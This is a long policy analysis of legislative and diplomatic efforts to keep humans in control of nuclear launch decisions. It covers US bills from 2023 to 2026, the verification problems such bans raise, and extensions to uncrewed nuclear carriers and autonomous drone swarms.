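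Lowther and McGiffin argued in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation* that the bill would weaken deterrence by telling Russia and China what America will not do, since an attacker should have to fear a response it cannot predict. But the Biden administration had already told them this in the posture review. The bill would have added some assurance that the next president could not quietly reverse the policy, which is what Lowther and McGiffin disliked about it.

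They also complained that the bill would hold back software that helps a president decide faster and better. This is mostly wrong, because the bill did not restrict software that processes warnings or presents options, unless it selected the targets. The bill would have ruled out the automated system they favour. They compare that system to an advance medical directive, which tells doctors what a patient wants if the patient can no longer speak. But a person checks that the patient is incapacitated before anyone follows a directive, whereas the automated system would assess the emergency without that check.

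Their remaining objection was that if America gives up automation by itself, Russia and China will have no reason to negotiate, and "strength-based cultures" will see the gesture as weakness. China did affirm human control jointly with the United States in November 2024, although America had no automated system to trade away. That was only a statement, and it does not show that Russia or China would accept a binding limit without getting something in return.

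AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 25 co-sponsors for the House version, five of them Republicans. But the Senate version never left committee, and BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023) records it as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

### Section 1638

By then Congress had passed a weaker provision, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy. It states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. According to AGORA's summary, AI should also not undermine nuclear safeguards by affecting how weapons function or how forces validate messages from their commanders. Congress added that AI could improve strategic communications, planning and the modelling used to maintain the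 stockpile.

A statement of policy describes what the country intends, but it doesn't prohibit anything, cut off money or require the Pentagon to report. Under the 2023 bill, an official who paid for an automated launch system would have broken the law if the system was then used. Under section 1638, the same official could say that the system did not "compromise" the principle, and Congress would have little to enforce.

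The wording is narrow too. It concerns the execution of the president's decisions, which people carry out in a normal launch by turning keys in missile silos and submarines. If a machine picked one of the president's prepared responses and sent the order to human crews, the crews' actions might satisfy section 1638 even though nobody had judged at the time whether the attack was real.

Still, section 1638 is in a statute, so a president can't undo it by issuing a new posture review. Members of Congress can also cite it if the Pentagon asks for money for a dead-hand launch system.

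The difference between a policy and a ban has mattered more since January 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that month to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. If suppliers can't set limits, the limits have to come from the law or the Pentagon's own rules, and section 1638 does not outlaw any use of AI.

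### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Several senators proposed bans in 2026. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first in March. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

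*AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Slotkin's office, says the decision to launch should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The clause in her bill, however, is about carrying out a launch. Read literally, it might forbid AI that routes the president's order around a damaged communications link, yet permit AI that urges the president to give the order. Government lawyers would probably interpret the clause according to its purpose, but a ban on automated launch should mention the decision.

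Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in June. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would also forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select nuclear targets, a ban her office calls an "absolute prohibition". AI could still help with decisions through "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other support, provided that it does not replace accountable human judgement. The Pentagon would therefore have to work out when recommending a target becomes selecting it. If software ranks 500 sites and a planner accepts the first 50, it seems fair to say either that the software recommended those targets or that it selected them.

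Gillibrand's bill also tries to make the human in the loop more useful. For AI applications that it classes as high-consequence, a category that includes uses in nuclear command, it would require:

- realistic testing and written approval from a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
- a named decision-maker, or chain of them, with enough training to know how the software fails;
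- access, as far as technically feasible, to the information behind important outputs;
- the practical ability to override the software or switch it off.

The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed such an application, or within 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances. These rules would address the objections of some critics who think a human launch decision is too weak a safeguard. But they could not give a president more time to decide, and a president is the person least likely to have had the training.

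The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the idea but not Gillibrand's whole proposal. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said she expected her bill to enter the base text of the fiscal 2027 defence act, a sign of bipartisan agreement. According to Liang, the draft the committee finished on 10 June mainly follows another bill, by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on launching nuclear weapons with AI.

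This is better drafted than Slotkin's clause because it covers the decision, and autonomous technology as well as AI. A dead hand made of simple sensors and fixed rules, much as Soviet engineers could build in the 1980s, might not count as AI. But the committee left out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Liang gives no reason. One possible reason is that planners already use software to prepare strike options, so a ban could have disrupted work that the Pentagon considers routine.

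| Text | Launch | Choosing targets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | No money to use an autonomous system without meaningful human control | Same restriction | Died in January 2025 |
| Section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" human action in carrying out the order | No restriction | Law |
| Slotkin's bill | No AI in "execution" | No restriction | Sent to committee, March 2026 |
| Gillibrand's bill | No AI in "execution" | No AI | Sent to committee, June 2026 |
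| Senate committee's draft | No AI or autonomous technology for the decision | No ban | Went into negotiations with the House |

The House was less specific. A draft from its Armed Services Committee has a section on updating Pentagon policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and Liang describes the House approach as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill on 22 July. The next day, according to BillTrack50 (2026), the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its own version.

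The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own draft and the House-passed bill. Its announcement does not mention the nuclear clause. The compromise, introduced as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. The United States would have its first legal ban on automated launch if the negotiators kept the Senate's wording; otherwise, section 1638 would remain the main law on the subject.

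### Biden, Xi and what followed

In September 2024 China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which used the broad formula. Two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the narrow one, human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China may have declined the blueprint for reasons other than its wording, since the document covered military AI in general and Beijing may have preferred to deal with Washington directly. But the two choices are consistent with wanting to keep AI available for early warning and decision support.

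The two leaders also discussed the need to consider the risks carefully when developing military AI. They did not agree on a definition of human control or a way to check it. Guerra, writing at about that time, thought Beijing's preconditions had stalled further progress.

Donald Trump and Xi do not seem to have renewed the statement. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet lists no joint affirmation by them in its entries for either country, and it says the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. The fact sheet could have missed a sentence in a summit communiqué, but its purpose is to record pledges of this kind.

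Both governments have since restated their positions separately, China in its white paper of November 2025 and the United States in its report of May 2026. Neither has withdrawn from the joint statement. Xi is still in office, but Biden, who made the statement with him, was succeeded by Trump, who has reversed many of Biden's policies.

### What would hold a future government to its word

None of the promises in the first table is a treaty, and except for section 1638, a government can drop any of them by publishing a new document. It could also abandon one without saying so. President Johnson publicly denied predelegation in 1964 while his instructions allowed it. A state that automated its retaliation to reassure itself, as the Soviet Union apparently did, could leave its published promise of human control unchanged for years.

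The best evidence that promises last comes from the United States. The Trump administration has rejected UN efforts on military AI and told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, but it repeated the nuclear promise almost word for word. This is only mildly reassuring, because no American government since 2022 is known to have wanted automated launch, so keeping the promise has required no sacrifice. The promise would be tested if a rival automated launch first, or if American submarines became easy to find.

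A legal ban would be harder to abandon, because Congress would have to repeal it or the Pentagon would have to break or reinterpret it. A president might also claim that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to fight a nuclear war. Laws are probably most useful long before such a war, during the years it would take to design a dead hand, connect it to the command system and get Congress to pay for it.

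Most of the American texts do not cover development. The 2023 bill limited only the use of such a system, and Slotkin's and Gillibrand's nuclear clauses forbid use without mentioning development. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, the same software would recommend a response to a living president and, in automatic mode, order it. The Pentagon could build all of it as decision support without breaking a ban on use, and in a crisis the president would only have to switch it to automatic mode.

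## What verification would require

If the Pentagon built a dead hand as decision support and left it in manual mode, Russia and China would have no way to tell. Nor could Washington tell if Moscow or Beijing had a similar system. Saltini and Pan wrote in 2024 that there is "no simple way to verify" national pledges of human control.

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a state is keeping its obligations. It is not expected to catch every violation. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the American official Paul Nitze's standard that if the other side broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. With launch software, there could be very little time to do so.

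### What an inspector would have to establish

The simplest rule would be that no system may start a nuclear launch unless a person orders it after the warning arrives. To verify compliance, an inspector would have to show that every route from a sensor to a missile includes a human act. An order may reach the same missile by more than one route. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that the Russian General Staff could send launch codes to crews in the field, or could bypass the crews and fire land-based missiles itself from war rooms around Moscow. In a remote launch, the General Staff's command is the only human act, so a program that issued that command would automate the land-based force.

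Inspectors who find a program with a forbidden role in the decision to use these weapons have proved a violation, but finding none does not prove that none exists. Missile inspectors have a similar problem with hidden missiles, though the consequences are smaller, because an undeclared missile adds one missile to an arsenal, while an undeclared program could automate much of the arsenal.

The inspector would also have to show that nobody could quickly change the system to act without a person's order. An inspection covers the system only as it is that day, and a software update could later remove the need for an order. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, switching to automatic mode would be enough to remove it.

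Finally, the human act has to be more than a formality. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons: A Commonsense Approach to Understanding Costs and Benefits*, imagines a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A wiring diagram would show a human in the loop, but the leader would know only what the machine had reported. An inspector could not distinguish this from a real decision by examining the equipment, and would need to find out how much time the person has, what other evidence they can see and what happens to an officer who refuses.

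Inspectors would also be unsure what to look for without an agreed definition of human control. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write that countries also define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China, the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers a wider range of infrastructure. Two governments could therefore each declare their NC3 free of automated launch while referring to different equipment.

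### Why missiles were easier to count

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, had a verification system that worked for years. Each country put a unique identifier on every missile, launcher and bomber and notified the other when it moved one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Inspectors could also pick a missile at random and confirm how many warheads it carried, according to a 2011 explanation by the State Department's Rose Gottemoeller, reported by the Arms Control Association. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that in about ten years the two sides carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, roughly six a day.

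Random checks suit missiles because missiles are large, slow to build and cannot be in two places at once. A state that wanted to cheat by fifty missiles would have to keep them hidden for years. Lin points out that a state could use satellites to watch a rival build silos and submarines or test missiles, but not to see software that engineers write indoors. He thinks even an inspector in the room would learn little, because the only way to know what a computer is doing is to read the code actually running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise that code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

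The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, but see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute internally, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

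This gap matters less for a ban on automated launch than for AI treaties in general. Inspectors checking such a ban need to know which instructions can reach the missiles, and they may be able to learn this without understanding the model that produced the instructions.

Other proposals for verifying AI treaties are poorly suited to the launch problem because they focus on hardware. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, studied nuclear inspections as a model for AI treaties and warned that checking compliance could be particularly hard. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports Baker's more hopeful conclusion that the difficulties might be manageable if inspectors focused on things they can verify, such as chips. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a related proposal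 to track how much computing power each country's military AI uses, much as inspectors track nuclear material.

Counting chips might reveal that a state was training a large military model, but a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically, needs very little computing power. Soviet engineers built most of one with 1980s computers, so a state could give up all its advanced chips and still automate its retaliation.

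Secrecy is a greater obstacle than the technology. Tracing every route a launch order can take would show inspectors how to stop it from arriving, whereas counting the warheads on a missile reveals little about that. For a state that fears decapitation, an inspection could therefore strengthen the fear that makes automated retaliation attractive.

Inspections also depend on political goodwill, even when they work. Russia stopped providing any New START data or notifications on 28 February 2023, when it told Washington that it was suspending the treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The treaty expired in February 2026. Washington could at least see that the notifications had stopped, but a government that secretly automated its retaliation would give no such sign.

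### The 1994 detargeting pledge

The United States and Russia have already made an unverifiable promise about how they set their weapons. In the *Moscow Declaration* of 14 January 1994 (Public Papers of the Presidents), Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would direct the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles, so that by 30 May at the latest "those missiles will not be targeted". According to the Federation of American Scientists, most types of American missile afterwards carried no targeting data. The older Minuteman III, whose computer requires a constant reference point, was set to aim at the open ocean.

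According to Blair, Russia put its missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The General Staff could restore those targets on all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds, with one order over a computer network called Signal-A, and American crews could re-aim their missiles just as fast. The Federation of American Scientists gives a looser estimate of "seconds to minutes".

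Neither the United States nor Russia could check whether the other had detargeted its missiles. *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (Weldon, 1997), given at a House hearing, quotes a July 1996 letter in which Defense Secretary William Perry admitted that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Weldon, a Republican congressman, had counted 130 occasions on which Clinton assured Americans that Russian missiles no longer pointed at them. He thought these assurances were weakening support for defence spending, so he had a reason to stress the threat, but Perry's letter supports him on verification.

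In June 1997 Weldon proposed that Clinton certify to Congress whether the United States could verify Russian detargeting, how long Russia would need to reverse it, and whether a missile launched by accident would return to its old target. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) reproduces the debate, in which the Democrat Ron Dellums agreed with the aim but objected that no president could certify such things. He suggested asking for a report instead.

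Supporters of the pledge argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Blair agreed that this was true of American missiles, which would land in the ocean, but said that a Russian missile would automatically switch back to its main wartime target at launch. If he was right, Russia could keep its promise without making Americans much safer.

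At a ceremony in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles targeted at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to another detargeting pledge. Inspectors could have checked warhead removal more easily, because it takes people and equipment, leaves something to count, and takes far longer than ten seconds to reverse. That November, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) argued for ending the practice of keeping missiles constantly ready to fire. A ban on automated launch would be easier to verify if it, too, required physical changes that take time to undo.

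### Six ways to check

States could use at least six methods to try to show that they keep people in charge. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it could show | What it would expose | How a state could cheat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government claims to do | Almost nothing | Build something else in secret | In use |
| Exchange of procedures and safety findings | Who is supposed to act, and which faults reviewers found | Weak points, if detailed | Leave out the system that matters | Proposed |
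| Demonstrations and exercises | That the system can wait for a person | Timing and procedures | Demonstrate one mode and use another | Proposed |
| Physical interlocks | That a launch through this equipment needs a person's action | The design of launch equipment | Build a route around them | In use at home; foreign checks only an idea |
| Tamper-evident records | That someone approved each recorded order | When people act and how fast | Send orders through an unrecorded channel | Proposed |
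| On-site inspection with secrets masked | That selected equipment takes orders only from people | Some code and wiring | Hide the program elsewhere or install it later | Proposed |

A government can easily publish a doctrine that contradicts its practice, as President Johnson showed when he publicly denied predelegation. Rivals can still compare a published policy with what the government buys and tests, and they can study its wording. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. This is reassuring about Russia's plans at the time, but the word "currently" implies that they could change.

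Exchanging information is a typical confidence-building measure. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a Center for a New American Security report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, recommends confidence-building measures for military AI and identifies nuclear operations as an area of particular risk. *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), an Institute for Security and Technology study sponsored by the State Department, proposes such measures specifically for AI in nuclear command.

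Governments could begin by exchanging their written rules on who must act between an alarm and a launch. They could add edited findings from the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends. A government could reveal, for example, that two of its safeguards turned out to depend on the same software, without naming either. A rival would learn almost nothing about compliance from this, but it might find the same mistake in its own system. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could also identify the features of AI they find most destabilising and develop a common way to assess the risks. They point to earlier cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authority.

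Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", which could include such exchanges. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the report does not connect this to nuclear command. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

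In a demonstration, the host might feed a simulated attack into a copy of its command system while foreign officers watched to see whether any order went out before a person acted. This would show that the system can be set to send no order until a person acts, but the host could change that setting as soon as the officers left.

Exercises might reveal more about whether the human decision is a formality. Suppose observers plant 20 false alarms and the officers on duty reject them all. If the officers' responses are independent, the observers can be 95% confident that the officers would accept no more than about 14% of such alarms. However, a host could bias the result by warning the officers beforehand or choosing its most sceptical ones.

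Su and colleagues propose agreements on behaviour as another way around the difficulty of banning a technology. Their models are two agreements between Washington and Moscow, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and another from 1989 on dangerous military activities. A crew can see when a foreign ship sails too close, but outsiders can't see a breach of a rule about who decides to launch, because an automated system that is switched on but has not fired looks the same to them as one that is off.

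**A physical interlock** is a break in a circuit that only a person can close, for example by turning a key. If every launch signal has to pass through it, software cannot complete the circuit. Without reading any code, an inspector can look at the switch, follow the wires on either side and seal the cabinet. To remove the interlock, an engineer would have to do physical work at every site.

It is hard to make sure that every launch signal passes through the interlock. Perimeter's command rockets were meant to send launch codes straight to the missiles, so a key switch in a bunker would not have blocked the codes. The interlock would have to be at each launcher, with a crew to operate it. Russia could then no longer fire missiles remotely if the crews were dead, an ability it may value as a guarantee of retaliation. The change would matter less for missile submarines, which already have crews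 on board, but no navy would let a rival inspect one on patrol.

**Tamper-evident records** would use a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting or rewriting an old entry leaves a detectable mismatch. Officers could sign every authorisation with a personal digital key. Each day, the host could then send its rival only the latest hash, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents but would allow the log to be checked later.

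Such a log would prove little about launches, because it would contain only tests and exercises until a war began. A program with access to an officer's key could also sign in the officer's name. Records of software changes might be more useful. Mittelsteadt suggests hashing approved code so that inspectors can later check whether anyone has altered it. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the computer was running the approved code, since the host could show them a clean copy and run something else.

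**Masked inspection** is Mittelsteadt's main proposal. He divides a system into "quarantine zones", which stay secret, and "verification zones", which the host opens to inspectors. The inspectors assume that AI may control anything in a quarantine zone. They read the code in a verification zone and trace where its instructions come from. The equipment passes if every instruction comes from a person and none can arrive from a quarantine zone, where a machine might have sent it. As a comparison, he says Apple would be much more willing to show inspectors the code for the iPhone's flashlight than the code for its whole operating system.

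Mittelsteadt had machines such as military drones in mind. A drone's weapon-release mechanism can be a verification zone while its navigation and sensors remain secret. Nuclear command is harder to divide this way, because the person who turns the key is usually obeying a coded order from elsewhere. If that order comes out of a quarantine zone, the crew may be carrying out a machine's decision. Inspectors would have to trace the order back to whoever made the decision, through the network that the state most wants to hide.

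Mittelsteadt also suggests leaving a monitor in place after the inspection. Computers give off faint radiation as they run, and a change in its pattern might show that someone had altered the code. But a government would be unlikely to accept a foreign device monitoring its launch computers, since the same radiation might reveal secrets. Mittelsteadt describes his proposals as "a list of possibilities, not answers", and says that engineers still have to work out whether they are practical.

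A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch would be even harder for outsiders to check. Saltini and Pan prefer a measurable safety goal partly because they think specific rules about AI would be "exceedingly difficult to verify". But to confirm that a state had met the goal, a rival would need to know how often that state's sensors, software and officers fail. That is more than it would need to know to look for a forbidden route, so in practice each state would probably assess its own compliance.

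### When inspection deters cheating

Suppose that secretly automating its retaliation is worth 10 to a government, and that exposure would cost it 50 in lost trust and hostile reactions. (The units are arbitrary.) With *p* as the chance of detection:

value of cheating = 10 − 50 × *p*

This falls below zero once *p* exceeds 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The calculation assumes that the government keeps its system after exposure. If it also had to dismantle the system, and so lost the 10, the threshold would be about 17%.

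Inspectors don't have to be very likely to find a forbidden program on any single visit, because repeated visits raise the chance of detection. If each visit has a 5% chance of finding the program, and the visits are independent, five visits have about a 23% chance of finding it.

Suppose that the government can delete the program in ten minutes and inspectors need an hour to get from the gate to the computers. If the government deletes the program before each visit and reinstalls it afterwards, inspectors will never find it, whether they visit five times or a hundred. A defector might still reveal it, but if the chance of that is 1%, cheating has an expected value of 9.5, and only a penalty above 1,000 would deter it.

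| Situation | Chance of detection | Value of cheating | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program stays in place, one visit | 5% | +7.5 | Over 200 |
| Program stays in place, five visits | 23% | −1.3 | Over 44 |
| Program deleted before every visit | 1% | +9.5 | Over 1,000 |
| Cheating requires two months of rewiring, with a surprise visit each month | 28% | −3.9 | Over 36 |

The last row assumes that inspectors have a 15% chance of noticing the work on each visit. Even at that rate, they have two chances to catch work that the government cannot hide in ten minutes. This is the main argument for basing a ban on physical interlocks.

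Inspectors can also falsely accuse an honest government, for example when a seal breaks by accident. If each monthly visit has a 2% chance of producing a false accusation, an honest government has about a 22% chance of facing at least one in a year. If it suffers the full penalty in each such year, it loses about 11 a year on average. The penalty then deters cheating only if cheating raises the chance of an accusation by more than 20 percentage points above that 22%. States would therefore need a way to investigate suspicious findings before punishing anyone, and the investigators might ask for the same access that the host had refused.

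A government might not need to cheat in peacetime. It could store a version of its software that can send orders by itself and install it only when a crisis begins. Until then, inspectors would find no automated launch system because none would exist.

A crisis can also raise the value of automation. A government that expects an attack on its leaders within days might value assured retaliation at 60. Dividing by the penalty of 50 gives a threshold of 120%, so even certain detection would not deter the government. Its rival would also not have time for the response that Nitze wanted. If the rival learned that its enemy had just automated its missiles, it might raise its own alert level, which would make the crisis more dangerous.

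States could instead ban parts of a dead hand that take years to build, such as a network of explosion sensors connected to the launch system. This would give inspectors much longer to find a violation. However, countries also need earthquake and radiation sensors for ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to look for the connection to the launch system, which could be a single cable.

### Promises that nobody can check

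Some advocates of confidence-building measures think a promise can help without verification because it serves everyone who makes it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that all countries have an interest in avoiding nuclear accidents involving AI, and that even an informal joint declaration by the major nuclear powers would help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might also agree on human involvement in early warning, since both want to avoid an unintended war.

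A state has less reason to copy a rival's cheating on automated launch than on missiles. If Russia secretly built 200 extra missiles, the United States might want more of its own. But if Russia secretly built a machine that retaliated only after nuclear explosions on Russian soil, an American copy would not protect anyone from it. The United States is not known to have automated its own retaliation after learning about Perimeter. A state that keeps its promise not to automate launch while a rival breaks it faces a greater risk of accidents, but it could not reduce that risk by breaking the promise too.

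A government that broke the ban in secret would also gain less from it, because it would have to announce its machine to get the bargaining power that Schwartz and Horowitz describe. The announcement would reveal the violation, so even an unverified ban would discourage governments from making automated threats. It would do much less about a machine that was kept secret, as Moscow did with Perimeter.

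Self-interest is least likely to keep states to a promise where the danger is greatest. The United States gives up little by renouncing automation, but North Korea's leaders would give up more, and a promise alone would not stop them from automating the decision if they came to trust a machine more than their own officers. The detargeting pledge required almost nothing and either side could reverse it in seconds, so it does not show that states keep difficult promises.

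An unverified promise can also persuade people that a danger has gone away. Clinton kept telling Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at them, even after his defense secretary admitted that nobody could verify it. A joint declaration on human control would be worth having, but a leader who signed one could truthfully say only that the other governments had made a promise.

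## Uncrewed carriers, other mass-casualty weapons and drone swarms

A ban on automated launch covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not what the weapon does after someone launches it or other weapons that might kill thousands of people. A wider ban would address more dangers, but states would have to give up weapons that some of them are building.

### Nuclear weapons that travel alone

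Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo with a nuclear warhead and a nuclear engine that is supposed to cross an ocean and strike the American coast. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads. In October 2025 President Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. Military blogs reported that the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, put to sea in August 2026, but neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had announced the voyage. Poseidon was still in testing in late October. Russian experts expect the first torpedoes to go on duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

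A person would presumably order the launch, as with a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall either. But Poseidon could take far longer to reach its target. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and a top speed of 110–130 kilometres an hour, so a full-length voyage would take more than three days. If leaders discovered after an hour that the order had been a mistake, an ICBM would already have landed, while Poseidon would have covered little more than 1% of its range. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire after a day, over two-thirds of the voyage would remain.

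A recall order would therefore be far more useful for Poseidon than for a missile, but it might not arrive, because seawater blocks most radio signals and the torpedo can reportedly dive to 1,000 metres. An enemy could also steal the recall code. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that uncrewed nuclear carriers could be hacked or slip out of control. The always/never dilemma applies here too, because a torpedo that can receive orders is easier for its owner to stop, and possibly easier for an enemy to stop as well.

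A Russian expert told Izvestia that the Poseidon torpedo could wait motionless at sea and attack when it received a signal. If a person sent the signal, the attack would comply with a ban on automated launch. If the torpedo attacked because signals from Moscow had stopped, it would be a dead hand. Outsiders could not tell the two designs apart. A Poseidon that waited on the ocean floor might also violate the Seabed Treaty, which forbids placing nuclear weapons there, but it is less clear that the treaty would cover one hovering above the floor.

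Uncrewed aircraft raise a different problem, because they might crash while carrying nuclear weapons on patrol, long before anyone decides to use those weapons. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that a state might want long-endurance nuclear drones to send a signal in a crisis or to strengthen its second strike. Keeping four drones in the air all year takes about 35,000 flight hours. If they crashed once every 100,000 hours (an invented rate), the state would lose a nuclear-armed drone about every three years in peacetime. Crewed bombers crash too, but their crews can deal with some faults and can question or refuse an order.

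States could require that a person be able to cancel any nuclear attack that takes longer than a few hours, or they could ban uncrewed nuclear carriers. The ban would be easier to verify because inspectors could count the weapons. The *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six Poseidons, so three such submarines would carry 18. But Russia would be giving up a weapon it has spent over a decade building, partly to get around American missile defences. The analyst Maxim Starchak, cited in Asia Times, notes that Poseidon falls outside existing arms control and that Russia does not have to notify Washington of its tests. Losing a weapon that is hard to destroy could also make a dead hand more attractive to Moscow.

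### Chemical, biological and radiological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban those weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. For countries that have joined them, a ban on autonomous use would change little legally, because a chemical attack is illegal whether a person or a machine orders it.

Kallenborn, whose warning about AI and nuclear weapons was discussed earlier, argues in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* that autonomous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons carry the highest risk and "should never be used". That is hard to dispute, but chemical and biological weapons under human control should never be used either. A separate ban on autonomous ones might suggest that the others are acceptable if a human orders their use. Human control also achieves less with chemical and biological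 weapons, because the wind can carry the agent to people nobody meant to attack.

A ban on autonomous use could matter more for states outside the conventions. North Korea has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Either might find it easier to accept this narrow ban than to renounce the weapons entirely, though a government that denies having such weapons would be reluctant to explain how it would use them.

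A narrow rule would probably not restrain a state that already breaks the broad one. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The narrow rule might do more to restrain suppliers. An ordinary cargo drone or a program for coordinating drones is not a chemical weapon, so a company may be able to sell it legally to a buyer who intends to misuse it. Kallenborn wants governments to avoid inadvertently exporting autonomous weapons to states outside a ban, and to keep the weapons from terrorists. Export controls could do this without a new treaty on chemical or biological weapons.

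No comparable treaty bans radiological weapons, so a prohibition on their autonomous use would be new law, but it would still let a state use them on a general's order. Banning the weapons themselves would make more sense. The lack of a treaty is also less alarming because radiological weapons, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cannot easily cause mass casualties, according to *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn 2020), a study for the US Air Force.

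### Kallenborn's case for treating swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In a drone swarm, the drones communicate and change their behaviour in response to one another. By this definition, a thousand drones that people steer separately are not a swarm. Kallenborn argues that a swarm should count as a weapon of mass destruction if it is armed and fully autonomous, meaning that it moves and chooses its targets by itself.

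The US government alone has used 20 definitions of weapons of mass destruction, so official definitions do not settle the question. Kallenborn instead asks why people treat these weapons differently from others, and finds three reasons.

| Reason for treating the weapons differently | Do armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify? |
|---|---|
| They can cause far more harm than conventional weapons | Yes, if the swarm is large enough |
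| They cannot spare civilians | Yes, as long as software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers |
| They harm people in unusual ways, such as disease or radiation | No, because the drones carry ordinary explosives or guns |

The argument about harm is that an army can keep adding drones until a swarm passes any threshold for mass destruction, whether 1,000 casualties or 2,000. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an announcement of a talk by Kallenborn, compares the technology's potential with that of chemical weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons.

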